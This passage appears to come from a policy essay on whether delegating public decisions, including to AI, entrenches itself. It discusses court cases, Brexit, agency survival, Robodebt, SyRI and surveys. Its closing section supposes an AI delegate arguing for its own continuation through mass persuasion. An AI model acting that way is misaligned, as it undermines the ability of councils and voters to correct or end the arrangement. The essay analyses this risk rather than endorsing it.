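On the same day, the Court reached a different result in a similar case about the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Members of its board serve fourteen-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents from before she took office. No president had done this in the bank's 111-year history.

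In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on as a Federal Reserve governor for the time being. Cook had argued, among other things, that her office was her property. The majority did not need to decide that question, because it read the Federal Reserve Act as entitling her to an explanation and a chance to respond before dismissal. It left open whether Trump could still remove her after a proper process.

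The majority also declared the Federal Reserve's protection constitutional. Roberts, who again wrote the opinion, relied on history. Congress had given the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, similar independence from the president, and he thought the Federal Reserve continued their tradition of keeping monetary policy free from political interference. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

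Justice Thomas disputed the history in his dissent, noting that the two early banks did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis, and that the Federal Reserve's founders took their model from Europe. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* also calls Roberts's version of the history convenient but questionable. The liberal justices also had doubts about treating the Federal Reserve as a special case. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025) reports that when the Court set the Federal Reserve apart in a 2025 order, Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that its independence has the same constitutional basis as that of the other agencies.

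If the history is weak, something else may explain the exception. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* argues that most of the justices made a policy judgment that political control of interest rates would have unacceptable consequences. It points to Roberts's remark that he saw no reason to "sow doubt" about such an important institution. In context, though, Roberts was explaining why the Court should settle the question now rather than in a later case, not why the bank should win. Kavanaugh came closer to a reliance argument, since he did not want to risk "destabilizing the U. S. economy" and said that a long-settled question should stay settled.

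Congress's reliance cannot explain why *Cook* came out differently from the FTC case. Sotomayor's dissent in the FTC case describes how Congress reconsidered the Federal Reserve's protection in 1935, heard from witnesses that *Humphrey's Executor* made that protection lawful, and kept it. Congress had therefore relied on the same precedent for both kinds of agency, but the Court rejected that reliance in the FTC case and didn't mention it in *Cook*.

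The public's reliance is a better candidate. Banks, borrowers and foreign governments hold long-term debts on the assumption that politicians do not set American interest rates. But the harm of upsetting those plans is different from the harm of political control over money, which would be just as bad in a country with a new central bank. Much of what Roberts and Kavanaugh wrote is about the second harm, and would support the Fed's independence even if nobody had planned around it.

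The majority opinion seems to come closest to protecting existing plans in a footnote, where the majority approves the Federal Reserve's present enforcement powers but warns that Congress may not be able to add new ones that have little to do with monetary policy. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, Justice Barrett asked in dissent whether all the existing powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy and, if not, whether they are "grandfathered in", meaning exempt because they already existed. The majority did not say. If they are exempt, the Fed keeps part of its authority because it has long held it, which is hard to reconcile with what Roberts said about adverse possession.

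The majority in *Cook* wrote that any change to the bank's protection must come from Congress. The decision therefore guards the arrangement against presidents and judges, but Congress can still remove the protection with an ordinary law, as it could before.

### The moral argument

A reliance interest can matter morally even where no court would protect it. The argument is roughly that when people have reasonably planned around an arrangement and ending it would harm them, anyone who ends it needs a stronger reason than would otherwise be enough, or should compensate them.

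People can easily exaggerate how much they planned on something. The landlord who converted two flats may have intended to convert them anyway, in which case he lost nothing by relying on the delegate. His claim covers only what he did because he expected the arrangement to last.

Whether the planning was reasonable is harder to settle, because "reasonable" can describe either a good prediction or a justified claim. A driver may notice that nobody checks the parking on her street after six and plan her evenings accordingly. Her prediction is sensible, but she has no complaint when a warden appears. She would have one if the city had written to tell her that parking was free after six. Coughlan was like a driver with such a letter, while the e-cigarette makers were more like a driver without one.

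There is also a risk of arguing in a circle, because whether it is reasonable to rely on a certain kind of arrangement depends on whether courts protect people who do. We therefore cannot decide what courts should protect just by asking what it is reasonable to rely on. We need a further reason to think the government owes something to people who relied on the arrangement.

The council can reply to all such claims that the ordinance lets it end the delegation at any time, so nobody was entitled to count on it and anyone who did took a risk. This objection is serious, but taken literally it would rule out too much. A legislature can repeal nearly any ordinary law, so nobody would be entitled to rely on tax rates, pensions or school places either, and people could hardly plan their lives.

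An exit clause is better seen as limiting what people may rely on. A tenant who has lived somewhere for five years on a weekly lease can't complain about having to leave, but she can complain if the landlord changes the locks without warning. People who know that a delegation is revocable may reasonably count on some notice, and on the city honouring decisions the delegate has already made. They have a much weaker case for keeping the delegation in place. The strength of their claims should also depend on how firmly the city said beforehand that the delegation was revocable, and whether it acted accordingly.

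Someone who planned reasonably and lost out isn't necessarily owed anything. A café next to the delegate's office will lose customers when the office closes, but few people would expect the council to pay for that.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to fill this gap. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, thought that secure expectations matter because they let people treat their lives as a whole and make plans, so a government that upsets them carelessly does general harm. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that people acquire claims by doing what just institutions have announced they will reward. That supports Mulder, who did exactly what the scheme required, but gives less support to those who profit from an unjust arrangement. Alexander Brown, in a 2017 book on legitimate expectations in public administration, emphasized whether the agency is responsible for creating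 the expectation. On that view the café has no claim, because the council never led its owner to expect anything, while a tenant with an approval letter from the city probably has one.

### Kaplow's objection

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow disputed the argument's conclusion in a 1986 article on legal transitions. He thought people should usually bear the losses from a change in the law, just as they bear the losses from a change in fashion or technology. If the government compensates them or exempts them from the new rule, it gives them free insurance, and people with free insurance take too many risks.

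Suppose a lettings company in the city can spend 100,000 on software that feeds the delegate's instant decisions into its own records. The software will bring in 150,000 if the delegation lasts and nothing if the city ends it, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening. The average return is 90,000, less than the cost, so the company should not build it. Suppose instead that the city promises to refund the cost if it ends the delegation. The company's average return rises to 130,000 (0.6 × 150,000 + 0.4 × 100,000), and it goes ahead. Taxpayers then pay 40,000 on average to support a project that loses 10,000 on average.

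Promising compensation to make reversal fair could also help entrench the delegate. The company would have little reason left to campaign against reversal, which lowers P. But the refund adds 100,000 to S, the switching cost, and if ten companies build the same software, S rises by a million. The council then becomes less likely to end the delegation, which makes the software a better investment and attracts more companies.

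Kaplow's argument works best for companies like this one, which can estimate the risk, spread their money over several projects and charge their customers a little more. A tenant on a low income can do none of these things, and no insurer will sell her a policy against losing her rent supplement. Kaplow could reply that the city should help her because she is poor, whether she lost her money through a change in the law or through illness. That is fair, but only if such help exists.

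The comparison with fashion is also imperfect, because a city could deliberately tempt a particular firm into spending money and then abandon it, which nobody designs fashion to do. Its officials might urge companies to build software for the delegate, enjoy faster lettings for a few years, and then end the arrangement without paying the companies anything. If changing its mind costs the city nothing, it may promise too much, and companies may come to ignore its promises. Compensation therefore seems more justified where the government asked for the investment than where a company saw an opportunity.

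### A company and a tenant

Suppose the council ends the delegation in year ten, while the AI software is in charge, and the lettings company asks for the 100,000 it spent on its link. The company could have read the exit clause before spending the money, and nobody had asked it to build anything. It was betting that the city would keep using the software, much as the e-cigarette makers were betting on an agency's habits. A few months' warning might be fair, but it is hard to see why the council should pay for the link or keep the software for the company's sake.

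A tenant has a different sort of claim. The software approved her for 300 a month, and the letter had the city's name at the top, so she left a flat that cost 700 a month and signed a twelve-month lease on one that costs 900. Four months later, a caseworker reviews her file and finds that the software misread her income and that she never qualified.

Contract lawyers, following a 1936 article by Lon Fuller and William Perdue, distinguish two ways of measuring a loss like hers. Her expectation loss is what she would have received if the approval had stood, which is 300 a month for the remaining eight months, or 2,400. Her reliance loss is what she lost by acting on the approval. She would have paid 700 a month in her old flat without any supplement and now pays 900, so she loses 200 a month, or 1,600 over the eight months. If the city means only to undo the harm of misleading her, 1,600 is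 the better figure.

The city can return the decisions to caseworkers tomorrow and still honour her letter until the lease ends. In an earlier example, the delegate wrongly refused 300 households and wrongly approved 300 others, with 100 a month at stake for each. If the council delays reversal by six months to protect the wrongly approved households, the wrongly refused ones lose 180,000 between them. If it reverses at once, corrects the refusals and lets the mistaken approvals run for six more months, the city pays 180,000 and no household loses anything in that time. Councillors who delay reversal because of reliance may be saving the city money at the expense of people who were never approved and so had nothing to rely on.

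Her claim would be weaker if she had only noticed a pattern. Suppose claimants tell one another that the software never counts income from evening delivery work, and she takes such a job because of this. She would be guessing how the system behaves, and could not fairly object if a caseworker applied the published rule. Her claim would be stronger if she had asked the city's own chat assistant whether the job would affect her supplement and it had told her no. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline is a private company and the sum was only about 650 Canadian dollars, but the reasoning seems to apply to a city at least as well, since an organisation that lets a machine answer questions on its behalf should expect people to act on the answers.

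The tenant who trusted the pattern could also lose her supplement without any reversal. If the supplier updated the software or the city changed suppliers, the new version might count delivery income from its first day, which would affect her just as if caseworkers had taken over. If the council thinks that people who planned around the system's behaviour deserve protection, it should protect them against updates too. A council that lets the supplier change the software at will can hardly use their reliance as an argument for keeping the delegation.

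## When delegated arrangements last and when they are undone

Most of the evidence that dependence protects an arrangement comes from benefit programmes, and a delegation usually gives people much less to defend. If the agency in the invented city decides applications ten days sooner than the old housing office did, households may be pleased, but hardly any would campaign to keep the faster decisions, and many could not name the agency.

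This could make delegations easier to undo than pensions, because few voters would miss the delegate, or harder, because few voters notice when the delegate's powers grow or its mistakes pile up. There are real examples of both.

### How European governments lost control

*The Path to European Integration* (Pierson, 1994), a working paper that became a journal article in 1996, explained how governments can lose control of bodies they have created. The members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had given the European Commission the power to propose laws and the European Court of Justice the power to interpret them. Many scholars of international relations thought the governments remained in charge because they had written the treaties and could take back any power that a delegate misused. Pierson agreed that this looked right at any single moment, but argued that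 over decades gaps opened between what the governments wanted and what the Community did.

Some gaps open because politicians care more about the next election than about who will hold a power in twenty years. Others come from unforeseen effects, which are common when one system covers farm prices, car exhausts and trade treaties, and national officials have no time to check everything. Governments also change, and a new one inherits laws it would not have agreed to. Meanwhile, citizens and companies adapt to the rules by making long-term commitments.

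Equal pay is his clearest example. France wanted the Community's founding treaty to harmonise social policy, but Germany did not, and Germany got its way. The governments included Article 119, a promise of equal pay for men and women, so that France could save face. The article had no effect for almost twenty years. In the 1970s, governments looking for a response to the women's movement that would demand little of them passed directives that gave the article some content. Interviews with national officials later showed that the negotiators had no idea how much force these directives would have. The Court used them to require changes to national pension and employment rules, and in 1984 a committee of the Irish parliament credited the Community with ending the "marriage bar", which kept married women out of some jobs.

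The governments could still stop the Court if they cared enough. In the Barber case, it ruled on retirement ages in employers' pension schemes, and employers feared they would have to pay for past years as well, at an estimated cost of up to £40 billion in Britain. After fierce lobbying, all the governments agreed to add a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited how far the ruling applied to past years.

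Governments rarely limit the Court in this way because they must all agree to a treaty change. If each of twelve governments had an 80 per cent chance of supporting some limit on the Court, and each decided independently, the chance that all twelve would support it would be about 7 per cent. Ordinary laws did not always need unanimity, but only the Commission could propose them, and it had little reason to propose laws that reduced its own power. The Commission and the Court also looked for chances to extend their authority. Leaving the Community became harder as societies adapted to it, until, in Pierson's view, exit was "virtually unthinkable".

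He criticised the rival theory because, once an outcome is known, scholars can nearly always think of national interests that would explain it. His own account carries a similar risk, because one could call any unwelcome ruling a loss of control even if the government had put up with some bad rulings for the sake of a Court that also bound its neighbours. The equal-pay case is convincing mainly because we have separate evidence of what the governments expected.

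### Britain leaves

On 23 June 2016, 51.9 per cent of voters in a British referendum chose to leave the European Union. The vote showed that exit was a real option, but leaving proved difficult and expensive. The House of Commons rejected the terms of withdrawal three times in early 2019. Britain left on 31 January 2020, and the old trading rules stayed in force until the end of that year. The Treasury first expected to pay £35–39 billion to settle past commitments. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that productivity will eventually be about 4 per cent lower than it would have been inside the EU, though nobody can observe what would have happened had Britain stayed.

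Britain had also lost capacity to negotiate trade agreements, because the European Commission had done this on its behalf since the 1970s. In 2017 the government therefore recruited Crawford Falconer, a former New Zealand trade ambassador, as its chief trade negotiation adviser, much as the invented city might hire caseworkers from elsewhere.

Several things help explain why Britain chose reversal despite its high cost. People who wanted Parliament to make the country's laws again could put a value on G, the expected gain, that no trade forecast would capture. The referendum also took the decision away from MPs, most of whom had wanted to stay. The ballot paper did not say what would replace membership, so people who wanted close ties with the EU and people who wanted almost none could both vote to leave. Much of the argument about the cost of leaving came after the vote.

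Britain had less to undo when it left the EU than most members would have, because it had kept the pound and its own passport checks. In July 2015, by contrast, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout, but with the banks closed and Greece's place in the euro at stake, their government accepted a similar deal about a week later. The Greek vote was not formally about leaving the euro, so the comparison is only suggestive.

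Even in Britain, the return of authority changed less than one might expect. To avoid gaps in the law, Parliament kept EU rules in force as British law. Ministers planned to let most of them expire at the end of 2023, but that May they dropped the plan and listed about 600 of the nearly 5,000 rules for repeal. In May 2025 the government agreed to negotiate a deal under which Britain would follow EU food standards again. Parliament can now change all these rules, as many Leave voters wanted, but companies had organised themselves around the existing rules, and in most cases a change did not seem worth the trouble.

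Brexit therefore refutes the prediction that no member would leave, but it fits the claim that leaving comes to involve large losses. It cannot show how large G must be before a country will accept them.

### How long agencies last

Studies of how long American federal agencies survive have reached very different results. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), found that 148 of 175 agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of 426 agencies created after 1945 had ended by the close of 1997. (He gives this as 62 per cent, but it works out at 59.) Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, found that 16 of 63 New Deal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term still existed in 2007.

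| Count | Agencies | Period | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 27 (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 created after 1945 | 1946–1997 | 251 (59%) |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created in 1933–1936 | to 2007 | 47 (75%) |

The main reason for the difference is that Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates, so an agency that began in 1934 and closed in 1945 appears in neither. More than half of the New Deal bodies lasted no longer than twelve years, and his method would have missed all of them. Many of his 1923 agencies were also already old, and some did work that every state needs. He counted only agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones. Boin and colleagues note that Kaufman admitted his selection favoured continuity.

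The counts also use different definitions of an ending. Lewis treated an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but created the Surface Transportation Board to do its remaining work, so this was not a reversal by the definition used here. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed in the same year, comes closer, because most of its functions ended with it. Lewis's 59 per cent is therefore a good measure of how often agencies disappear, but it greatly overstates how often governments take back or give up delegated authority.

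Politics strongly affected which agencies ended. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president at its creation, and about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both at the agency's creation and the other party controlled both later. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up by itself.

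This last result looks more like formal protection than feedback, since ending a statutory agency usually takes a new law. Lewis found no clear effect of size, though large agencies should have lasted longer if they had more people to defend them. His measure of size was crude because it recorded only whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, but using the size of the budget made no difference.

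Many of the New Deal bodies ended in their first twenty years and few after that. This pattern seems to fit entrenchment better, since it would appear if agencies became harder to remove each year, but it can also appear when none of them do. Suppose 50 fragile agencies each have a 20 per cent chance of ending every year, and 50 sturdy ones have a 1 per cent chance. In the first year, about 10.5 per cent of all the agencies end. Ten years later, about 5 fragile agencies and 45 sturdy ones remain, and only 3 per cent end in a year, because most of the fragile ones have gone.

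The New Deal group included eight emergency relief agencies, which lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Democrats had created the New Deal agencies, and a Democratic president and Congress ended 83 per cent of those that closed. Many of the closed agencies had probably finished their work.

An agency can also last without a lobby or a growing number of dependants. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, pointed out that politicians cannot undo a termination and that replacing the agency costs money. A council that only suspects its delegate is failing may therefore have good reason to wait for more evidence. If the evidence is always weak, the council may wait a very long time.

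### Central banks

An expiry date can end a delegated arrangement without a repeal vote. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 for twenty years. In 1811 the House of Representatives shelved the renewal by one vote, and in the Senate the vice president broke a tie against it. By then there were many more state banks, and some resented a rival that restrained their lending. The government struggled to pay for the War of 1812 without a national bank, and in 1816 Congress chartered a second one, again for twenty years.

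In 1832 both houses voted to renew the Second Bank's charter. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Jackson won re-election that autumn, then moved the government's deposits to state banks, and the charter lapsed in 1836. The bank had a constituency that included borrowers across the country and Senator Daniel Webster, whom it paid as its lawyer. With no expiry date in the charter, Jackson would have needed a new law to abolish the bank, and its majority in Congress would have been more than enough to block one.

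Modern central banks seldom have an expiry date, and since the 1980s far more governments have given them independence than have taken it away. The economist Davide Romelli, who coded the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023, found that reforms increasing their independence slowed after the 2008 financial crisis and picked up again from 2016.

Central banks are a useful test because voters rarely march to defend them. But they have a small, wealthy constituency that reacts quickly. In March 2021 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the governor of the central bank four months after appointing him, because the bank had raised interest rates. On the next trading day the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent. A government that interferes with a central bank can see some of the harm within hours, while the harm from taking back rent-supplement decisions would take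 years to appear.

That warning did not stop Erdoğan, who had already dismissed two other governors since 2019. The bank cut rates as he wished, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. After his re-election in 2023 he appointed new managers and let them raise rates steeply. Turkish law still described the bank as independent through most of this, so an index based on laws would miss much of what happened. The attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve was likewise a dispute about control of the delegate, and it left the delegation in place.

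Governments can also change a delegate's instructions while leaving the decisions with it. New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, with price stability as its main goal, then added employment to the bank's objectives in 2018 and removed it in 2023. Two governments got the change they wanted without taking over interest rate decisions.

### Arrangements that undermine themselves

The feedback described so far mostly makes arrangements harder to end. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued in 2015 that scholars had neglected self-undermining feedback, in which a policy weakens its own support. They described several ways this can happen. A policy can impose losses that organised groups did not expect, and politicians can win votes by drawing attention to those losses. New alternatives can also appear as people learn what is wrong with the present arrangement.

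Britain's membership of the EU had such an effect. In 2004 Britain let people from eight new member states in central and eastern Europe work there immediately. A study for the Home Office had forecast 5,000 to 13,000 net arrivals a year. Far more came, partly because Germany and most other members kept their labour markets closed for several years. Immigration then became a main theme of the Leave campaign. Pierson had described this sort of unintended consequence, but he expected it mostly to weaken governments' control, not to give people a reason to leave.

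People react more strongly to losses than to gains, which can protect a delegate when reversal would take something away from them, but can threaten the delegate when they blame it for what they have already lost. A city council candidate who finds three hundred wrongly refused households can campaign on their cases, even if most of them had never complained.

Other policies fail because they never gain much support. Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer examined this problem in a 2013 article on the limits of policy feedback in the United States, whose cases include the Affordable Care Act. People will not defend benefits they cannot see, particularly when the losses are obvious. Poor design can leave a policy without the money or administration it needs to gain support. Opponents may also take office before the policy is established.

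Successors hostile to an agency can stop much of its work without the harder step of repealing its powers. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to supervise lenders. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work, and that July Congress cut the ceiling on its funding by almost half. The bureau still had its legal powers, but much of its job was left undone.

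An automated system for deciding benefits has several of these weaknesses. Faster decisions save each applicant a little time, and taxpayers barely notice the savings, but a family whose payments stop will notice immediately.

### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from a trial in 2015 until November 2019. Software compared welfare records with tax records to find people who had received too much. For many of them, the tax office had only yearly totals, so the system spread their income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The system would assume she had earned 1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she had no job, and would send her a debt notice. She would then have to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips several years old.

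A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. Many paid money they did not owe. Two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving these demands testified before the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

The fault was public long before the scheme ended. Newspapers covered it heavily from the end of 2016, and both the national ombudsman and a Senate committee reported on it in 2017. The government made adjustments but kept going. It had already counted the expected recoveries in its budget, so stopping would have left a shortfall. A lawsuit finally stopped it. Victoria Legal Aid took the case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. It stopped raising debts from averaged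 income alone, and the following year it announced refunds.

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) lasted about six years, from its legal basis in 2014 to a court ruling in February 2020. It let public bodies combine data on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it in only a few projects, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, and in 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that it had not yet uncovered any fraud. We know much less about who was harmed than we do about the Australian case, because the authorities did not tell people that the system had flagged them.

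Civil rights groups, two writers and a trade union federation sued. The district court in The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system chose people. The government did not appeal.

Both lawsuits made the comparison of G with S + P irrelevant, because a government that has lost in court cannot keep an unlawful system on the grounds that ending it would be difficult. These systems were also easy to end, since Australia still had welfare staff who could check claims and SyRI produced only leads for investigators. Neither system had run long enough to have the effects that ten years of full delegation had on the hypothetical housing office.

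The authorities also kept using the general method. Australia continued to match welfare and tax data, with more checking. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by its opponents, that lets groups of public bodies pool and analyse personal data.

Robodebt and SyRI became famous because they went wrong and somebody sued. A harmful system that nobody has challenged leaves no court ruling to study, so we cannot tell from these two cases how often governments withdraw automated systems. A list of scandals misses the systems that survive, whereas Kaufman's two lists missed short-lived agencies.

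### What people think when they hear about dependence

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how the public reacts to the prospect of delegation to AI that is hard to reverse. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain through the survey company Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government might work, one each on checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and deciding which defendants get bail.

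For each topic, participants saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The first described officials or judges doing the work, with their delays and mistakes. The second described an AI system that did it faster or more consistently. The other three repeated the second and each added a problem. In the dependency version for tax and welfare, the government had laid off most of its experts, could not find the cause of a systematic error and could hardly return to human decisions. In the contestability version, people had little real chance of challenging a decision, and in the assessability version, nobody knew how the system reached one.

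After each description, participants rated their trust in the government and their sense that people like them were losing control, each from 1 to 7. The averages were as follows.

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
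| AI, with poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The AI system raised trust by half a point when participants heard only about its benefits, but they still felt less in control. When they heard about dependency, trust was half a point below the level for human officials (margin of error 0.40 to 0.63). The share who felt a loss of control, meaning those above the middle of the scale, rose from 45.4 to 81.6 per cent. In the three versions that mentioned a problem, 65.6 to 70.5 per cent wanted the state to use less AI.

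Wuttke and colleagues announced in advance that they would compare every version with the human one. Comparing with the version that described only the benefits better isolates the effect of the warning, because the rest of the text was identical. In that comparison, learning about dependency lowered trust by one point and raised the sense of lost control by 0.93.

The results for welfare, the subject closest to rent supplements, were weaker. The dependency version lowered trust by only 0.24 compared with human officials, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.056). Participants trusted the government less to begin with when they read about the existing welfare office, which may have left less trust to lose. Loss of control still rose by a large amount, 1.20 points.

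We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the reaction was to dependence itself. The dependency version for tax and welfare also mentioned layoffs and unexplained errors, which would worry people even if reversal were easy. No version described a government equally dependent on a private contractor with human staff, so we do not know whether participants objected to AI in particular. In a separate trial of the questions with 301 people, even the version that described only benefits made participants more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI.

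Such a study is even less able to show that voters would force a reversal. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently to real systems than to invented ones. Participants read a paragraph written to make the problem clear, and they could not move on for thirty seconds. In a real city, somebody would first have to discover the dependence and then get residents to pay attention to it. The questions also didn't ask anyone to change their vote, or to accept higher taxes or months of delay while the government hired and trained new officials.

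A government could also become more dependent while becoming less popular. If residents learn that their housing office can't work without the software, P may fall, because councillors would gain votes by promising to end the arrangement. But residents would be angry because S had become very high. They might elect a new council that then found it could not afford to keep its promise.

After more than two years of bad news about Robodebt, Australian voters re-elected the government that ran it in May 2019, though the election also involved many other issues.

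## Whether delegation to AI would entrench itself faster or more strongly

Robodebt and SyRI each did one narrow job with data that governments already held. The AI systems that have spread since 2022 can write software, draft letters and hold a conversation, so organisations can hand them many more kinds of work. People who expect this to make delegation to AI unusually hard to undo are often making two claims. The first is that the difficulty of reversing it would rise faster, leaving less time to change course while that is still easy. The second is that the difficulty would eventually reach a higher level, so that a mature AI arrangement would be harder to end than a mature pension scheme.

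A simple formula separates the two. Suppose the reversal cost R starts at zero and rises towards a maximum M, covering half of the remaining distance every h years. After t years it is

R(t) = M(1 − 2^(−t/h))

Suppose also that the invented council expects to gain 6 from taking the decisions back, so it will act only while R is below 6.

| Invented arrangement | M | h, in years | When R reaches 6 |
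|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | 12 | 8 | after 8 years |
| Faster | 12 | 2 | after 2 years |
| Stronger | 24 | 8 | after 3.3 years |
| Fast but weak | 5 | 2 | never |

The stronger arrangement traps the council after 3.3 years, even though it takes as long as the agency to get halfway to its maximum. So if a council is trapped after three or four years, we can't tell whether its arrangement was fast or strong. The weak arrangement matures quickly, but the council could still end it after fifty years.

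The formula treats the expected gain as fixed, but AI systems have been improving, and each improvement leaves the council with less to gain from going back to caseworkers. An arrangement that lasts only for this reason is a success, and by the earlier test it isn't entrenched.

### How quickly it spreads

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than four years later, hundreds of millions of people were talking to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Congress created Social Security in 1935, but the program didn't pay its first monthly pension until 1940, and most older Americans weren't drawing one until about 1960. An agency that expands to a second city has to hire and train more staff, while a software supplier can serve that city with another copy of the same program.

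Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than the public. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, it would take more than four years for half of all firms to use AI. Large companies are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

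*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A housing office that moved at that speed would go from a small trial to delegating most of its work in about fifteen months. But Anthropic sells Claude and produced the figure itself, and the figure doesn't show who decides what the code should do.

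Comparable figures for governments are scarcer. The American health department gave a chatbot to all its staff in December and switched it off a few months later, which shows that a whole organisation can both adopt and drop such a service quickly.

None of these numbers measures delegation. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter is using AI but has not handed over a decision. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that most adoption measures don't separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away, and suggests adding evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. We can be fairly confident that AI reaches people faster than earlier arrangements did, but much less confident about how quickly they come to depend on it.

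### Where the skills go

The evidence that people lose skills when they use AI was mixed. Studies found a decline among Polish doctors but no clear decline among Norwegians. Those studies also could not capture one way in which delegating to software differs from delegating to an agency.

When the invented city hands its decisions to an independent agency, it loses the caseworkers' skills, but those skills mostly move to the agency. If the council changes its mind, it can hire people from the agency who have been deciding applications every day. When the city hands the decisions to software, nobody goes on doing the job, so the wider society loses the skills too.

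This is one of the better reasons to expect delegation to AI to entrench itself more strongly as well as faster. The speed itself makes the entrenchment stronger, because cities that all switch within a few years will have no caseworkers to lend one another.

However, countries are unlikely to delegate at the same pace. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. A country that had delegated everything might find people elsewhere who still knew how to do the work, as Britain did when it hired a trade negotiator from New Zealand. Finding such people would be easier for trade talks than for rent supplements, whose rules are local.

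### Suppliers and rivals

Pensioners needed decades to acquire a powerful lobby, but the companies that sell AI already have money, lobbyists and political funds. Jedlička describes leading AI research as done by a handful of very large corporations, with support from investors and government agencies. He imagines their employees forming an "AI-loyalist" bloc with service firms and others whose income depends on AI, which would defend further expansion. Such a bloc would be a dependent constituency in the sense used here, and it could exist before the first contract begins.

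He thinks an opposing bloc is just as plausible. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Such opposition probably fades as the people who lost their jobs move on, so reversal may be politically easy at first and harder later, even though the suppliers are well organised from the start.

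Rivalry between states could also strengthen an arrangement. An army that stops using AI might give its enemies an advantage, whereas a city that takes back its rent-supplement decisions gives none to the city next door. Suppose two states would each gain 6 from returning certain military decisions to officers, and the reversal cost is 4 for each. A state that acts alone also loses 5 in military advantage. That leaves a gain of 1, which is less than the reversal cost, so it keeps the AI. If both states act together, neither loses its advantage, and each state's gain of 6 exceeds its reversal cost.

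The forty housing offices had a similar problem that a national law could solve, but no authority can impose a law on two rival states. Each state would have to be able to check that the other had kept its word. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. That precedent is encouraging, although missiles are easier to count than decisions made by software.

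### A delegate that can argue its own case

Officials have often defended their own programmes, as the administrators of Social Security did after the Second World War. An AI delegate could do so in thousands of private conversations at once, and the best available evidence suggests it would be good at it.

Hackenburg and colleagues, several from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare.

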